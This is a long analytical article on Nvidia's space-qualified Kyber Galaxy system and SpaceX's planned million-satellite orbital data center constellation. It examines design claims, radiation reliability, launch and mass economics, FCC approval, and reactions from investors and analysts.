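Kyber Galaxy's design is probably unfinished. *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two companies "have co-designed" the system, but Nvidia's release describes the codesign as under way. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) says the system is a third of the size and weight of the ground rack, while GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) reports that Nvidia is still aiming for those figures.

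Nvidia also calls the design "space-qualified", which normally means that hardware has passed tests for launch vibration, vacuum, extreme temperatures and ionizing radiation. Nvidia does not seem to have published results from any such tests for Kyber Galaxy, so the term may describe a goal for the finished system.

### Why put 72 GPUs on one satellite?

A large language model split between satellites would run very slowly, as it would on Kepler's network, so it makes sense to keep all the GPUs that share a model on the same satellite. Nvidia has published figures of 3 and 3.6 terabytes a second for each GPU's link to the others in the ground rack, and either is thousands of times the capacity of one of Kepler's laser links.

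If Kyber Galaxy has as much memory as the ground rack, its GPUs will have 20.7 terabytes in total. That is enough to hold 37 copies of Kimi K2.5, the trillion-parameter model that does not fit on one Rubin GPU. One satellite could then answer users' questions by itself, and only the questions and answers would travel to and from the ground.

### What Nvidia changed for orbit

The ground rack connects its GPUs with thousands of copper cables. Launch vibration can loosen connectors and wear through insulation. Kyber Galaxy has no cables, so its circuit boards presumably plug directly into one another. Removing the cables also saves space. A damaged board is harder to replace than a damaged cable, but this matters less in orbit because nobody would be there to replace either.

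Nvidia also chose low-outgassing materials. In a vacuum, plastics, glues and lubricants slowly release trapped gases, especially when warm, and the gases can condense on colder surfaces nearby. The resulting film blocks light from reaching solar cells and makes a radiator's white coating absorb more sunlight. The usual test heats a sample to 125°C in a vacuum for 24 hours. To pass, the sample must lose no more than 1% of its mass, and no more than 0.1% may condense on a cooler plate.

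Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026) quotes Space.com as listing "single-event upset recovery" among the system's features. With 72 GPUs, upsets would be routine. At the rates Google measured in proton tests of its own AI chip, 72 chips would have 10 to 14 silent errors and four to six uncorrectable memory errors a week, and about two chips a year would crash. Rubin is a different chip with more memory for particles to hit, so its rates could be quite different.

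A fault in one GPU can stop the others if they are all running one model together. Good recovery would restart only the affected GPU, reload its part of the model and repeat the lost work. This does not help with silent errors, because the computer cannot recover from an error it has not detected.

Pumped liquid carries heat from the chips to radiators that unfold after launch. The radiators have to fold because a full ground rack would need a 60°C panel of about 370 square meters, far too large to launch flat.

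Nvidia says on its space page that partners provide the cooling, along with the spacecraft, solar arrays, communications and launch. In March, Huang had said that Nvidia's own engineers still had to work out the cooling. SpaceX, or whichever company builds the satellite, now has to do most of that work.

### Mass and power

Kyber Galaxy weighs about half a tonne, according to Faisal. The figure comes from a minor outlet, but it fits the target of one-third the weight of a ground rack, which weighs about 1.4 tonnes.

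The smaller computer would save about 0.9 tonnes per satellite, only 11 to 13% of the combined weight of the computer, solar panels and radiators. In Turyshev's model, the panels and radiators for a ground rack weigh 5.6 to 6.7 tonnes, depending on the rack's power setting, so making them lighter could save much more.

The smaller box also needs less shielding. Covering a standard rack (about 0.6 by 1.1 by 2.2 meters) with 10 millimeters of aluminum would take about 240 kilograms. A box of the same shape with a third of the volume has about half the surface area, so it would need about 115 kilograms.

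Nvidia does not seem to have published a power figure for Kyber Galaxy. A ground rack draws about 191 or 227 kilowatts, depending on the power setting. Making the box smaller does not reduce that but triples the heat produced per liter, which cold plates can handle because they sit directly on the chips. Nvidia could run the chips more slowly to save power. On its space page, it promises only "NVL72-class performance", which does not commit it to the ground rack's full speed.

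### Thirty-two CPUs, and another Kyber

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026) lists 32 CPUs, which is almost certainly a mistake. Vera Rubin pairs each CPU with two GPUs, so 32 CPUs would leave eight of the 72 GPUs without one. Udinmwen's *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (2026) gives the correct number, 36.

EconoTimes also compares Kyber Galaxy's size with that of a "Kyber rack", while other outlets compare it with the NVL72 rack. Kyber is Nvidia's name for a different, later ground rack, which Nvidia has described as connecting 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, the successors to Rubin.

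Kyber Galaxy's name and GPU count suggest that it may be a single chassis from a Kyber rack, fitted with ordinary Rubin GPUs, but Nvidia has not confirmed this. Lockwood, who examined a Kyber rack on display at GTC in March, describes two chassis with 18 sleds each. Each sled has sockets for four GPUs and two CPUs, so one chassis has room for 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. (The figure of 576 counts each of the four pieces of silicon in a Rubin Ultra separately.) A single-chassis design would also help explain Kyber Galaxy's small size and lack of cables, since Kyber's sleds plug into a shared circuit board.

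### SpaceX's million satellites

SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026, for permission to operate up to one million satellites as orbital data centers. In its notice of the application, the FCC (2026) quotes SpaceX as calling the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use all the power of its star. Even a million ground racks at full power would use less than a millionth of a billionth of the Sun's output.

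SpaceX gave the FCC a more practical reason for the satellites on March 16, the day Nvidia announced Space-1. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), the company said they would help meet surging demand for AI computing.

SpaceX said on August 4 that it was working with Nvidia to design the computer for Starmind AI1, its first satellite model, according to Arkolith's *SpaceX Puts Nvidia's Rubin Chips Into Orbit*. On August 24, Nvidia (2026) announced that the first-generation satellite would use an "optimized" Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia made the announcement with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX therefore has its own use for the computing and does not depend entirely on outside customers.

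Each satellite measures 70 to 75 meters, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. That is about the wingspan of a large airliner. In Turyshev's model, a satellite needs 1,100 to 1,300 square meters of solar panels to run a ground rack. Panels running the full length of a Starmind satellite would have to be about 15 to 18 meters wide. That width is plausible, although the radiators would also need room.

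A million satellites with one Kyber Galaxy each would carry 72 million Rubin GPUs. If each system drew as much power as the ground rack, together they would use 191 to 227 gigawatts, between a third and a half of average US electricity use. SpaceX would probably switch to newer chips long before it launched that many.

The first launch is due in late 2027. ServerNews' *SpaceX и NVIDIA разрабатывают вариант Vera Rubin NVL72 специально для космоса* (2026) gives the fourth quarter, with larger numbers to follow in 2028, and Techzine's *SpaceXAI sends Nvidia’s Vera Rubin into space* also expects the first system by late 2027. Neither company seems to have named a mission or an exact launch date. Nvidia gave no timeline in its August announcement, according to StorageReview's *SpaceXAI Adopts NVIDIA Vera CPUs for Grok* (2026). In the small print of that announcement, Nvidia reserves the right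 to change the features and timing of its products and disclaims liability for delays or non-delivery.

The plan also depends on Starship, which first reached orbit only in September. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, expects space to become the cheapest place for computing. He said in Nvidia's release that reusing the whole rocket would make it possible to launch Starmind at scale. Any further delay to Starship could easily delay Starmind.

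### The FCC's decision

The FCC partially approved the constellation on November 25, 2026. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) quotes the order as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part". The conditions include limits on the radio frequencies SpaceX can use and safeguards against interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

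The approval allows six combinations of altitude and orbital tilt and sets four deadlines, listed in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). The last column of the table below shows the launch rate SpaceX would need between one deadline and the next.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Average pace since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | – |
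| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 a year |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 a year |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 a year |

The first deadline is easy to meet because SpaceX plans to launch six years before it, but the last is extremely hard. The panels, radiators and computer estimated above would weigh 6 to 7 tonnes per satellite, not counting structure and propulsion. A Starship carrying 100 tonnes could launch about 15 such satellites, so SpaceX would need about 45 launches a day in the final two years. Launching earlier would spread out the work, but satellites that last only five years would need replacing before 2040. The figure of one million satellites is best read as an upper limit on what SpaceX may launch.

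Astronomers and space safety groups had objected to the plan. Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, asked for a review of how so many launches and reentries would affect the atmosphere. If the satellites lasted five years, 200,000 would burn up each year once the constellation was complete, more than 11 times the number that worried astronomers about Starcloud's plan. The FCC responded in its order that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval.

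By that date, the FCC had approved only one application for orbital data centers, SpaceX's. Starcloud's and Cowboy Space's applications are much smaller but raise many of the same objections, so the FCC's view of its jurisdiction should help them too.

### What happened to Space-1?

Nvidia has not said whether it renamed Space-1, absorbed it into Kyber Galaxy or dropped it. The main evidence is its space page, which it rewrote between the beginning of November and December 2.

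| | November 1, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer for orbital data centers | Space-1 | Kyber Galaxy, in NVL72 and NVL4 classes |
| Performance claim | Up to 25 times more AI computing per GPU | "NVL72- and Vera Rubin NVL4-class performance" |
| Computers for onboard use | Jetson Orin and IGX Thor | Jetson Orin and IGX Thor |
| Companies named in the text | Eight orbital data center partners, plus Planet | Five makers of computers based on Nvidia's Jetson modules |

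Space-1 most likely became the smaller version of Kyber Galaxy. On the ground, an NVL4 has four GPUs, and according to StorageReview, the Space-1 slide in Huang's keynote also showed a four-GPU module. The smaller version would also suit the smaller spacecraft Nvidia had in mind for Space-1. But Nvidia may have started a new design instead, or it may still be developing Space-1 without advertising it.

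The 72-GPU version is unlikely to be Space-1 under a new name. Nvidia announced its plan to adapt the NVL72 for Starmind in August without mentioning Space-1, and it still listed Space-1 on its page more than two months later. It seems to have treated the two as separate products for at least that long.

The change matters most to the companies that planned to fly Space-1. Cowboy Space hoped to do so in 2027 and Starcloud in late 2028. The NVL4-class system they may get instead could need about 13 kilowatts at the ground hardware's higher power setting, more than the 8 kilowatts a Starcloud-2 satellite can supply. Starcloud-3, with 200 kilowatts, could power about 15 of these smaller systems, or one 72-GPU system at the lower power setting.

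## What computing in orbit would cost

Starmind, Starcloud's constellation and Cowboy Space's satellites would have to compete with data centers on the ground. Turyshev's model, the source of the solar panel and radiator figures above, also calculates how much a company could spend on each kilogram of satellite and still match the price of ground infrastructure.

### Mass per kilowatt

The model divides the satellite into four parts and expresses each in kilograms per kilowatt delivered to the computers:

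mass per kilowatt = solar panels + batteries + radiators + rest of the spacecraft

Each kilowatt of computing requires 1.25 kilowatts of power, which takes 12.5 kilograms of solar panels at 100 watts per kilogram. Electrical losses, aging and a small allowance for lost sunlight raise the panel mass to 16.9 kilograms. The radiators add 12.5 kilograms.

Batteries add no mass in Turyshev's example because the satellite stays in sunlight by flying above the line between day and night. In an ordinary orbit with 36 minutes of shadow, batteries storing 200 watt-hours per kilogram would add about 6 kilograms by the model's formulas. The solar panels would also need to be almost 10 kilograms heavier to charge the batteries while running the computers.

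The rest of the spacecraft adds 5 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt, for a total of 34 to 59. The largest item is usually the computers' packaging and cooling hardware, which weighs 3 to 12 kilograms per kilowatt in a one-megawatt satellite. Kyber Galaxy's lighter design could reduce this. A ground rack weighs about 6 kilograms per kilowatt, and Kyber Galaxy would weigh about 2 if it draws the same power as the ground rack.

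### What each kilogram may cost

For orbit to compete, the satellite has to meet this condition:

(launch + construction cost per kilogram) × mass per kilowatt ≤ ground infrastructure cost per kilowatt

Turyshev puts the cost of ground infrastructure, meaning the building, cooling and electrical equipment, at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. He leaves out the computers because they cost about the same on the ground and in orbit. His central example is a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, so to match the ground cost, launch and construction together would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram.

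SpaceX charges $74 million for a Falcon 9 that can lift up to 22,000 kilograms, or about $3,364 per kilogram with a full load. Launch alone therefore costs 3.4 to 13.5 times the allowance. Even if launch fell to $200 per kilogram, the company would have only $50 to $800 left to build each kilogram of satellite, and $50 is roughly twice what a new car costs per kilogram.

This comparison leaves out electricity and lifespan. Computing in orbit saves on electricity, which costs US data centers $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt a year according to Google's Suncatcher study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. But a ground building lasts much longer than a satellite. If the building lasts 15 years and each satellite lasts five, the company has to buy three satellites. Counting both effects, and ignoring interest, the allowance becomes about $155 to $710 per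 kilogram.

### Communications, use and lifetime

Even a cheap satellite needs enough capacity to exchange data with the ground. Turyshev assumes a laser link with a peak speed of 200 gigabits per second and a satellite that can reach a ground station 20% of the time. Clouds and technical overhead reduce the average speed further, to about 26 gigabits per second. For a one-megawatt satellite in use 80% of the time, that allows 14.8 gigabytes of data transfer per kilowatt-hour of computing. A ten-megawatt satellite with the same link would have a tenth as much per kilowatt-hour.

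He concludes that interactive services closely tied to users or stored data on Earth are a poor fit for orbit. That seems too strict for chatbots. Gaalema and colleagues estimated that a Rubin-like GPU uses about 0.2 joules per token, so one kilowatt-hour produces about 17 million tokens. That is roughly 70 megabytes of text, about 1/200 of the limit. Users would still need a relay network to reach the satellite when it is out of range of a ground station.

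Relay prices could be a bigger problem than capacity. In one of Turyshev's examples, buying relay service is cheaper than building ground stations only if the service costs less than about 1 cent per gigabyte. At Kepler's $8 rate, relaying the text from one kilowatt-hour of computing would cost about 55 cents, several times what the electricity would cost on Earth.

Computers that sit idle or repeat lost work also raise the cost of each useful calculation. Suppose a 72-GPU system runs one long job and radiation causes five uncorrectable memory errors a week, in line with Google's proton tests. The system spends a minute saving its progress every hour. Each error takes five minutes to recover from and destroys half an hour of work on average. Saving, recovery and repeated work would then take about 3.5% of the system's time. Idle time from a shortage of customers could easily add more to the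 cost than these errors do.

Losing whole satellites matters more. If a satellite has a constant failure rate λ and a planned life of T years, the cost of each year of computing rises by this factor:

λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

At a failure rate of 10% a year, a satellite planned to last five years works for 3.9 years on average, which raises the cost by 27%. At 20% a year, the cost rises by 58%. Turyshev chose these rates as illustrations, since nobody has operated enough data center satellites to measure the actual rate.

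### Three kinds of work

Turyshev applies the model to three kinds of work and finds that two of them can pay much earlier than the third.

One is processing data collected in space, such as satellite images. The computer doesn't have to be cheaper than one on the ground, because it saves on communications or lets the satellite act before its next contact with Earth. For the imaging satellite in the earlier example, an Orin drawing 40 watts would add about 1.6 kilograms at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, and launching that on a Falcon 9 would cost about $5,400. Sending ship detections instead of full images over Kepler's network would save almost $12,000 a day. That saving could also quickly cover the cost of the Orin itself and the engineering.

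Computing can also be added to a relay network, as Kepler does. The network's customers already pay for the satellites, lasers and operations, so computing revenue has to cover only the costs that computing adds. Turyshev describes a reference cluster that weighs 49 kilograms per kilowatt, including 20 for the spacecraft and shared equipment. If the relay business paid for all 20, computing revenue would have to cover about 40% less mass.

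That alone would not make it competitive, because launching the remaining 29 kilograms on a Falcon 9 would still cost almost $100,000 per kilowatt. Computing on a relay network makes sense mainly for work that benefits from running there, such as routing traffic or storing frequently used files. Much of the advantage disappears if the operator has to add lasers or ground stations to handle the extra work.

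General computing for users on Earth has neither advantage. It needs light, long-lived satellites, cheap launches and steady use all at once. Starmind, Starcloud's constellation and Cowboy Space's satellites mostly fall into this category. Turyshev considers the best candidates to be long calculations with little data to send, such as simulations and offline video rendering.

Training very large models in orbit is harder than inference because the computers must constantly exchange results. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* compares 8,000 satellites with 8,000 racks on the ground. If each satellite has laser links only to its neighbors, about 89 links connect the two halves of a flat formation, and 400 connect the halves of a cube-shaped one. In a typical ground network, 4,000 links connect the two halves even with one link per rack, and real racks have more. The paper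 concludes that inference in low orbit may be feasible but that training the largest models there is unlikely to be competitive.

### Why Google and Musk are more optimistic

Google bases its estimate of launch costs on Starlink satellites, which weigh about 20 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram and a five-year life, launching one costs about $810 per kilowatt a year, within the $570 to $3,000 that ground data centers pay for electricity. Google therefore considers $200 the price at which launch might stop being prohibitive. At the $3,600 per kilogram it uses for Falcon 9, launch costs $14,700 per kilowatt a year.

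Google says this is not a full economic analysis. It leaves out the cost of building the satellites, which would add about $400 per kilowatt a year for every $100 per kilogram. It also leaves out the cost of the buildings on the ground that orbital data centers would replace. Starlink's figure of 20 kilograms per kilowatt is based on the power its panels generate in full sunlight, while Turyshev's 40 is based on the power that reaches the computers.

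Still, Starlink is evidence that the satellite in his model may be too heavy. Its panels and radiators alone weigh almost 23 kilograms per kilowatt even under ideal conditions, while the Starlink figure covers a whole satellite. Starlink does not have to cool a data center, but SpaceX knows how to build light satellites in large numbers.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* quotes Musk's estimate that within two to three years "the lowest-cost way to generate AI compute will be in space". He assumes 100 kilowatts per tonne and no ongoing operating or maintenance needs. One gigawatt of capacity would then weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram, compared with $35 billion to $60 billion for a complete data center on the ground.

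If Musk is right about the mass, he has a strong case. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, Turyshev's allowance rises to between $1,000 and $4,000 per kilogram, and even a Falcon 9 launch falls near the top of that range. But the best solar panels in the range Turyshev considers, at 165 watts per kilogram, would use up all 10 kilograms. Musk's figure requires much lighter panels, as well as radiators and computers that weigh very little. His timing also looks too early, since the first Starmind satellite is not due until late 2027.

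### How cheap could launches become?

Google's study projects that launch prices will fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if SpaceX's lowest price keeps falling by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubles. Getting there from Falcon Heavy's $1,800 per kilogram would take almost ten more doublings. SpaceX would have to launch about 370,000 tonnes, or about 180 Starship flights a year for ten years, each carrying 200 tonnes.

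The forecast is very sensitive to the trend. Google found rates of roughly 18 to 24%, depending on the data it used. At 24%, SpaceX would need to launch only about 100,000 tonnes, but at 18% it would need about 860,000.

Google also estimated Starship's cost from its planned design. Without reuse, a launch would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram. Using each part ten times would cut that to about $60, and using it 100 times would cut it to about $15, including about $8 for fuel. Expensive repairs between flights could raise the $15 figure to $38.

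At a 75% profit margin, the highest estimate Google cites for SpaceX, a launch that costs SpaceX $60 per kilogram would cost its customers $240. The same margin on a Falcon 9 would put SpaceX's own cost at about $840 per kilogram. SpaceX could therefore afford Starmind well before Starcloud, which has to buy its launches, could afford a similar constellation.

Starship is still a test vehicle. By mid-November 2026, SpaceX had caught each of its two stages at the launch tower, but never both on the same flight. SpaceX had caught the booster, the rocket's first stage, on three flights before November 13, according to Boyle's *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (2026). On November 13, the company diverted the booster to a splashdown in the Gulf of Mexico. The upper stage reached orbit and released 26 Starlink satellites, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches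 15th Starship flight test* (2026).

The launch tower caught the upper stage for the first time the next day, after 22.5 hours in flight (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026). The catch was important progress because Google's lowest estimates depend on reusing both stages. But it does not show that SpaceX can fly the stage again quickly and cheaply. Foust's *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (2026) describes rapid reuse as the next thing SpaceX has to demonstrate. The company does not seem to have published a price per kilogram for Starship.

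### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows only launch cost, spread evenly over the satellite's life. The first row combines the Falcon 9 price with Turyshev's central example.

| Case | Launch price per kg | Mass per kW | Satellite life | Launch cost per kW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | $3,364 | 40 kg | 5 years | $26,900 |
| Longer life | $3,364 | 40 kg | 10 years | $13,500 |
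| Musk's mass | $3,364 | 10 kg | 5 years | $6,700 |
| Cheaper launch | $200 | 40 kg | 5 years | $1,600 |
| Google's estimate | $200 | 20 kg | 5 years | $810 |
| Cheaper launch and Musk's mass | $200 | 10 kg | 5 years | $400 |

Launch price makes the biggest difference because it could fall by a factor of 17, while the satellite's mass varies by a factor of four and its life by a factor of two. At $200 per kilogram, launch costs no more than ground electricity in many places, even for a heavy satellite. The disagreement is then about the cost of building the satellite, which neither Google nor Turyshev estimates. Mass affects that cost too, because a lighter satellite needs less material and usually less hardware.

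A longer life helps less than the table suggests. By its tenth year, a satellite would be running very old chips.

### The price of the GPUs

GPUs are expensive both on the ground and in orbit. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts computing hardware at $12 billion to $20 billion for a one-gigawatt data center, or $12,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt. At that rate, a 227-kilowatt rack would cost about $2.7 million to $4.5 million. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt would cost $8,000 per kilowatt to launch, less than the computers on board.

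The GPUs also lose value as newer ones do more computing per watt. Turyshev uses a loss of 20% a year as an example. Combined with a 10% annual failure rate, a satellite planned for five years delivers only as much value as 2.6 years of up-to-date computing. He calculates that this raises the cost of computing by 93% compared with a satellite that never fails or ages.

But GPUs on the ground age just as fast. At the same 20% rate, they would deliver the equivalent of about 3.2 years, so orbit's disadvantage is closer to 22%.

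Delays also add to the cost. If a GPU waits six months longer for launch and testing than it would for installation on the ground, it loses almost 10% of its value before it is used. That loss is $1,100 to $1,900 per kilowatt, nearly as much as the $2,000 cost of launching Musk's 10 kilograms at $200 per kilogram.

Failures are expensive for the same reason. A technician on the ground can replace a broken power supply and keep the GPUs running, but in orbit the same fault could make every GPU on the satellite unusable. At a 10% failure rate, the lost GPU time would cost about $650 to $1,100 per kilowatt a year, which is more than the cheapest electricity on the ground. Even with free launches, orbit might not be competitive with a data center where electricity is that cheap.

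Operators could replace only the computers and keep the solar panels and radiators, which age more slowly. According to a later paper by Turyshev, described in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026), this would cut the mass of replacement launches by 43%, but the cost per calculation by only 10%, because the new processors and memory are so expensive. Replacing the processors but keeping older memory or network hardware would make each calculation cost 15% more than with entirely new computers, because the old parts would slow down the new chips.

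That paper also gives a more complete cost comparison, which assumes that computers are replaced every four years. It finds that computing in orbit would cost 19 to 29% more than on the ground at current electricity prices, even with launches at $100 per kilogram. The two would cost the same if ground electricity rose to about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Tomaswick notes that this is more than three times the industrial price in states like Texas and higher than the 21 cents industrial users pay in California.

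Some customers might pay 19 to 29% more if they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. But orbital data centers could not relieve much of the power shortage soon. Turyshev cites projections that the average power use of US data centers will grow by 17 to 46 gigawatts between 2023 and 2028. Putting a tenth of the lower figure in orbit would mean launching 68,000 tonnes of satellites at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, or 680 Starship launches carrying 100 tonnes each.

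## How investors and industry reacted

On Nvidia's earnings call of February 25, 2026, less than three weeks before he announced Space-1, Huang told investors that the economics of orbital data centers were "poor today" but that he expected them to improve. *Jensen Huang Thinks Orbital Datacenters Have Poor Economics Right Now* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that he also listed the advantages of space, including abundant energy and plenty of room. Daily Maverick (2026) quotes him as saying on the call that "the only way to dissipate is through conduction". He presumably meant radiation, the term he used in the March keynote.

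### Share prices in March

Nvidia's shares rose only slightly more than the market on the day of the announcement. They closed at $183.22 on March 16, up 1.65% from the previous trading day, according to *Stock Market Today, March 16* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.22%, about 0.4 percentage points less. That difference is small for a stock that had fallen 1.58% the Friday before (IBTimes Australia, 2026).

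| Date (2026) | Company | Share price | Market | Other company news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 16 | Nvidia | +1.65% | Nasdaq Composite +1.22%, S&P 500 +1.02% | $1 trillion sales forecast, new chips |
| March 19 | Planet | +8.7% | S&P 500 –0.3% | Annual results due after the close |
| March 20 | Planet | +25.2% | – | First trading day after the results |
| December 1 | Nvidia | +2.7% | Nasdaq 100 +1.7% | Growth forecast, Huang's questioning in Congress |

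Even the small gain on March 16 probably had little to do with space. In the same keynote, Huang forecast at least $1 trillion in AI chip sales through 2027. The shares briefly jumped more than 4.3% on that forecast, according to GMT Eight's *Jensen Huang GTC Keynote Full Text* (2026), then lost most of the gain before the close. Huang made the forecast early in the keynote and turned to space an hour and 45 minutes in, according to Fortune (2026).

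The trillion-dollar forecast was also less dramatic than it sounded, because it covers an extra year. Huang's $500 billion forecast, made a year earlier, ran only through 2026. Fortune says investors mainly wanted to know how long the data center boom would last and whether Nvidia could keep its lead as customers moved from training to inference. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Makes Trillion-Dollar Forecast at Annual Product Expo* (2026) mentions the space chips as an aside, after the forecast and other products.

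*NVIDIA sports solid gain as GTC conference kicks off* (2026), a market update from the last hour of trading, credits Huang's remarks with lifting two other stocks. Amazon was up 1.9% by then, and CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, was up 5.5%. Huang had praised Nvidia's partnership with CoreWeave and said OpenAI's technology was coming to Amazon's cloud.

Nvidia's share price is not evidence that investors considered Space-1 worthless, either. The company was worth about $4.4 trillion, so a product worth $4 billion to its shareholders would have moved the price by only about 0.1%, too little to distinguish from the effects of the day's other news.

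Shares in Planet, the only one of the six companies that is listed, rose 25.2% on March 20. After the market closed the day before, the company had published *Planet Reports Financial Results for Fourth Quarter and Full Fiscal Year 2026*, which reported record revenue of $308 million and a 79% increase in its order backlog, to more than $900 million. SatNews' *Planet Labs* (2026) attributes the rise in the shares partly to Planet's move into onboard AI.

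The results are a better explanation. They cover a year that ended on January 31, well before Nvidia's announcement, and Planet did not detect its first airplanes from orbit until March 25. The 8.7% gain on March 19 came before the results, so some of it could reflect enthusiasm about Nvidia, but investors may have been expecting good results.

### What space could add to Nvidia's revenue

Analysts do not seem to have published a forecast of Nvidia's space revenue, which Nvidia does not report separately. They have mostly commented on timing. In Schwab Network's *Caleb Silver's NVDA GTC 2026 Takeaways, Mag 7 Conviction Trends* (2026), Caleb Silver of the financial website Investopedia called the company's space plans ambitious but possible in the long term. The consulting firm Bain & Company thinks orbital data centers could begin to scale up in the early 2030s. In *Are Orbital Data Centers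 the Future of AI Infrastructure?*, Lux Research considers them unlikely to replace the largest data centers on the ground.

Any estimate has to start from Nvidia's size. The company had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, more than half of the $215.9 billion it made in all of fiscal 2026. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of the quarter's revenue. The other $8.2 billion came from edge computing, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The edge computing figure presumably includes the Jetson computers that fly on satellites.

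The table compares three possible sales with that revenue. The assumed prices are $3,000 for an Orin module and $2.7 million to $4.5 million for a 72-GPU system, the estimate used above for a ground rack.

| Sale | Value | Time Nvidia needs to take in as much |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler's 40 Orin modules | $120,000 | 8 seconds |
| 1,000 systems like Kyber Galaxy | $2.7–4.5 billion | 2 to 4 days |
| 50,000 such systems a year | $135–225 billion a year | 3.5 to 6 months |

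Onboard computing is therefore too small to matter to Nvidia's shareholders, and even 1,000 orbital systems would hardly show up in a year's results. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, said on December 1 that the company already makes more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month (Zheng, 2026, *黄仁勋在闭门问询中错过GTC，英伟达收涨2.7%*).

The last row shows the pace SpaceX would need between its first two FCC deadlines, in 2033 and 2035. At that pace, space would be a major business for Nvidia if SpaceX were still buying its chips. But some of those sales would replace sales on the ground. Orbital sales add to Nvidia's revenue only when the customer would otherwise have bought fewer GPUs, for example because it could not get enough electricity.

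Nvidia has other reasons to be interested in orbital data centers. In Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang told an analyst that the company invests to expand its "ecosystem", the developers and companies that build on its technology. Helping a few satellite companies costs Nvidia very little, and if orbital data centers succeed, their software will already run on CUDA.

Nvidia also owns part of SpaceX. *Nvidia's Secret $21 Billion SpaceX Windfall* (Duprey, 2026) values the stake at about $21 billion and traces it to an investment in an AI startup, presumably xAI, which merged with SpaceX. A 10% change in SpaceX's value would change the stake's value by about $2.1 billion. Over the next few years, Nvidia could easily gain more from this stake than from selling SpaceX computers for orbit.

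### "Peak insanity"

The harshest criticism came from Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who wrote that the rush to build orbital data centers had reached "peak insanity". He expects it to be decades, if ever, before they usefully analyze data from Earth for users on Earth.

heise online's *Peak insanity* describes Ray's reasons. Launches cost too much, and the links to and from orbit are too slow to send data up for processing and bring the results back. Cooling depends on inefficient systems such as ammonia loops, and repairs would require sending engineers into space. Ray also worries that companies will neglect data centers on the ground while the "bubble" lasts. He suggests building them underwater or in places such as Iceland and the Saudi desert.

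Cost is his best argument. In Turyshev's later paper, orbit is still more expensive than the ground even with launches at $100 per kilogram, and Google does not expect prices to fall even to $200 before about 2035. Forethought is more optimistic and estimates that orbit could compete at around $100 per kilogram if the servers and cooling systems become somewhat lighter. On any of these estimates, a competitive orbital data center is probably at least a decade away, which makes "for decades" believable but not certain.

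His other arguments are weaker. Slow links rule out moving huge archives to orbit and back, but a chatbot's questions and answers are tiny by comparison. Operators plan to replace broken satellites, so they do not need engineers in space, although they lose the expensive GPUs on board.

Cooling is difficult, but a satellite's radiators can be smaller than its solar panels. Forrester's *SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition* goes further than Ray, arguing that heat could limit orbital data centers more than launch capacity does. It bases this on the huge radiators that multi-megawatt satellites would need. SpaceX, however, plans to spread the computing over satellites of roughly 200 kilowatts, each of which could manage with a radiator panel not much larger than a tennis court.

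Nvidia's Chen Su replied to Ray in Network World that today's customers use Nvidia's chips for edge computing, such as processing data for disaster recovery and weather forecasts. This is true, but it does not answer Ray's objection. According to heise online, Ray also expects computers in orbit to process data collected there, including by Earth observation satellites. He objects to sending data up from Earth to be processed in orbit.

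Su's reply therefore defends Jetson Orin and IGX Thor well, but not Space-1, which Nvidia was promoting for orbital data centers. It is an even worse fit for Nvidia's plans since December, when the company proposed moving inference work from the ground to orbit, an idea Ray considers unrealistic.

Ray acknowledges that he could be wrong. He advises companies afraid of missing out to watch launch prices, and says governments may push the projects forward whether or not they make economic sense. He also expects the work to produce useful inventions in cooling, links between satellites, and ways to share computing among them.

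### What rivals and customers did next

Google launched a prototype satellite in October 2026, sooner than it had planned, and had an AI model running on it within a month. Bisnow had reported in March that Google would launch two by early 2027. Starcloud had run an AI model in orbit on an H100 almost a year earlier, but Google can use its own chips and does not need to persuade outside customers to buy them.

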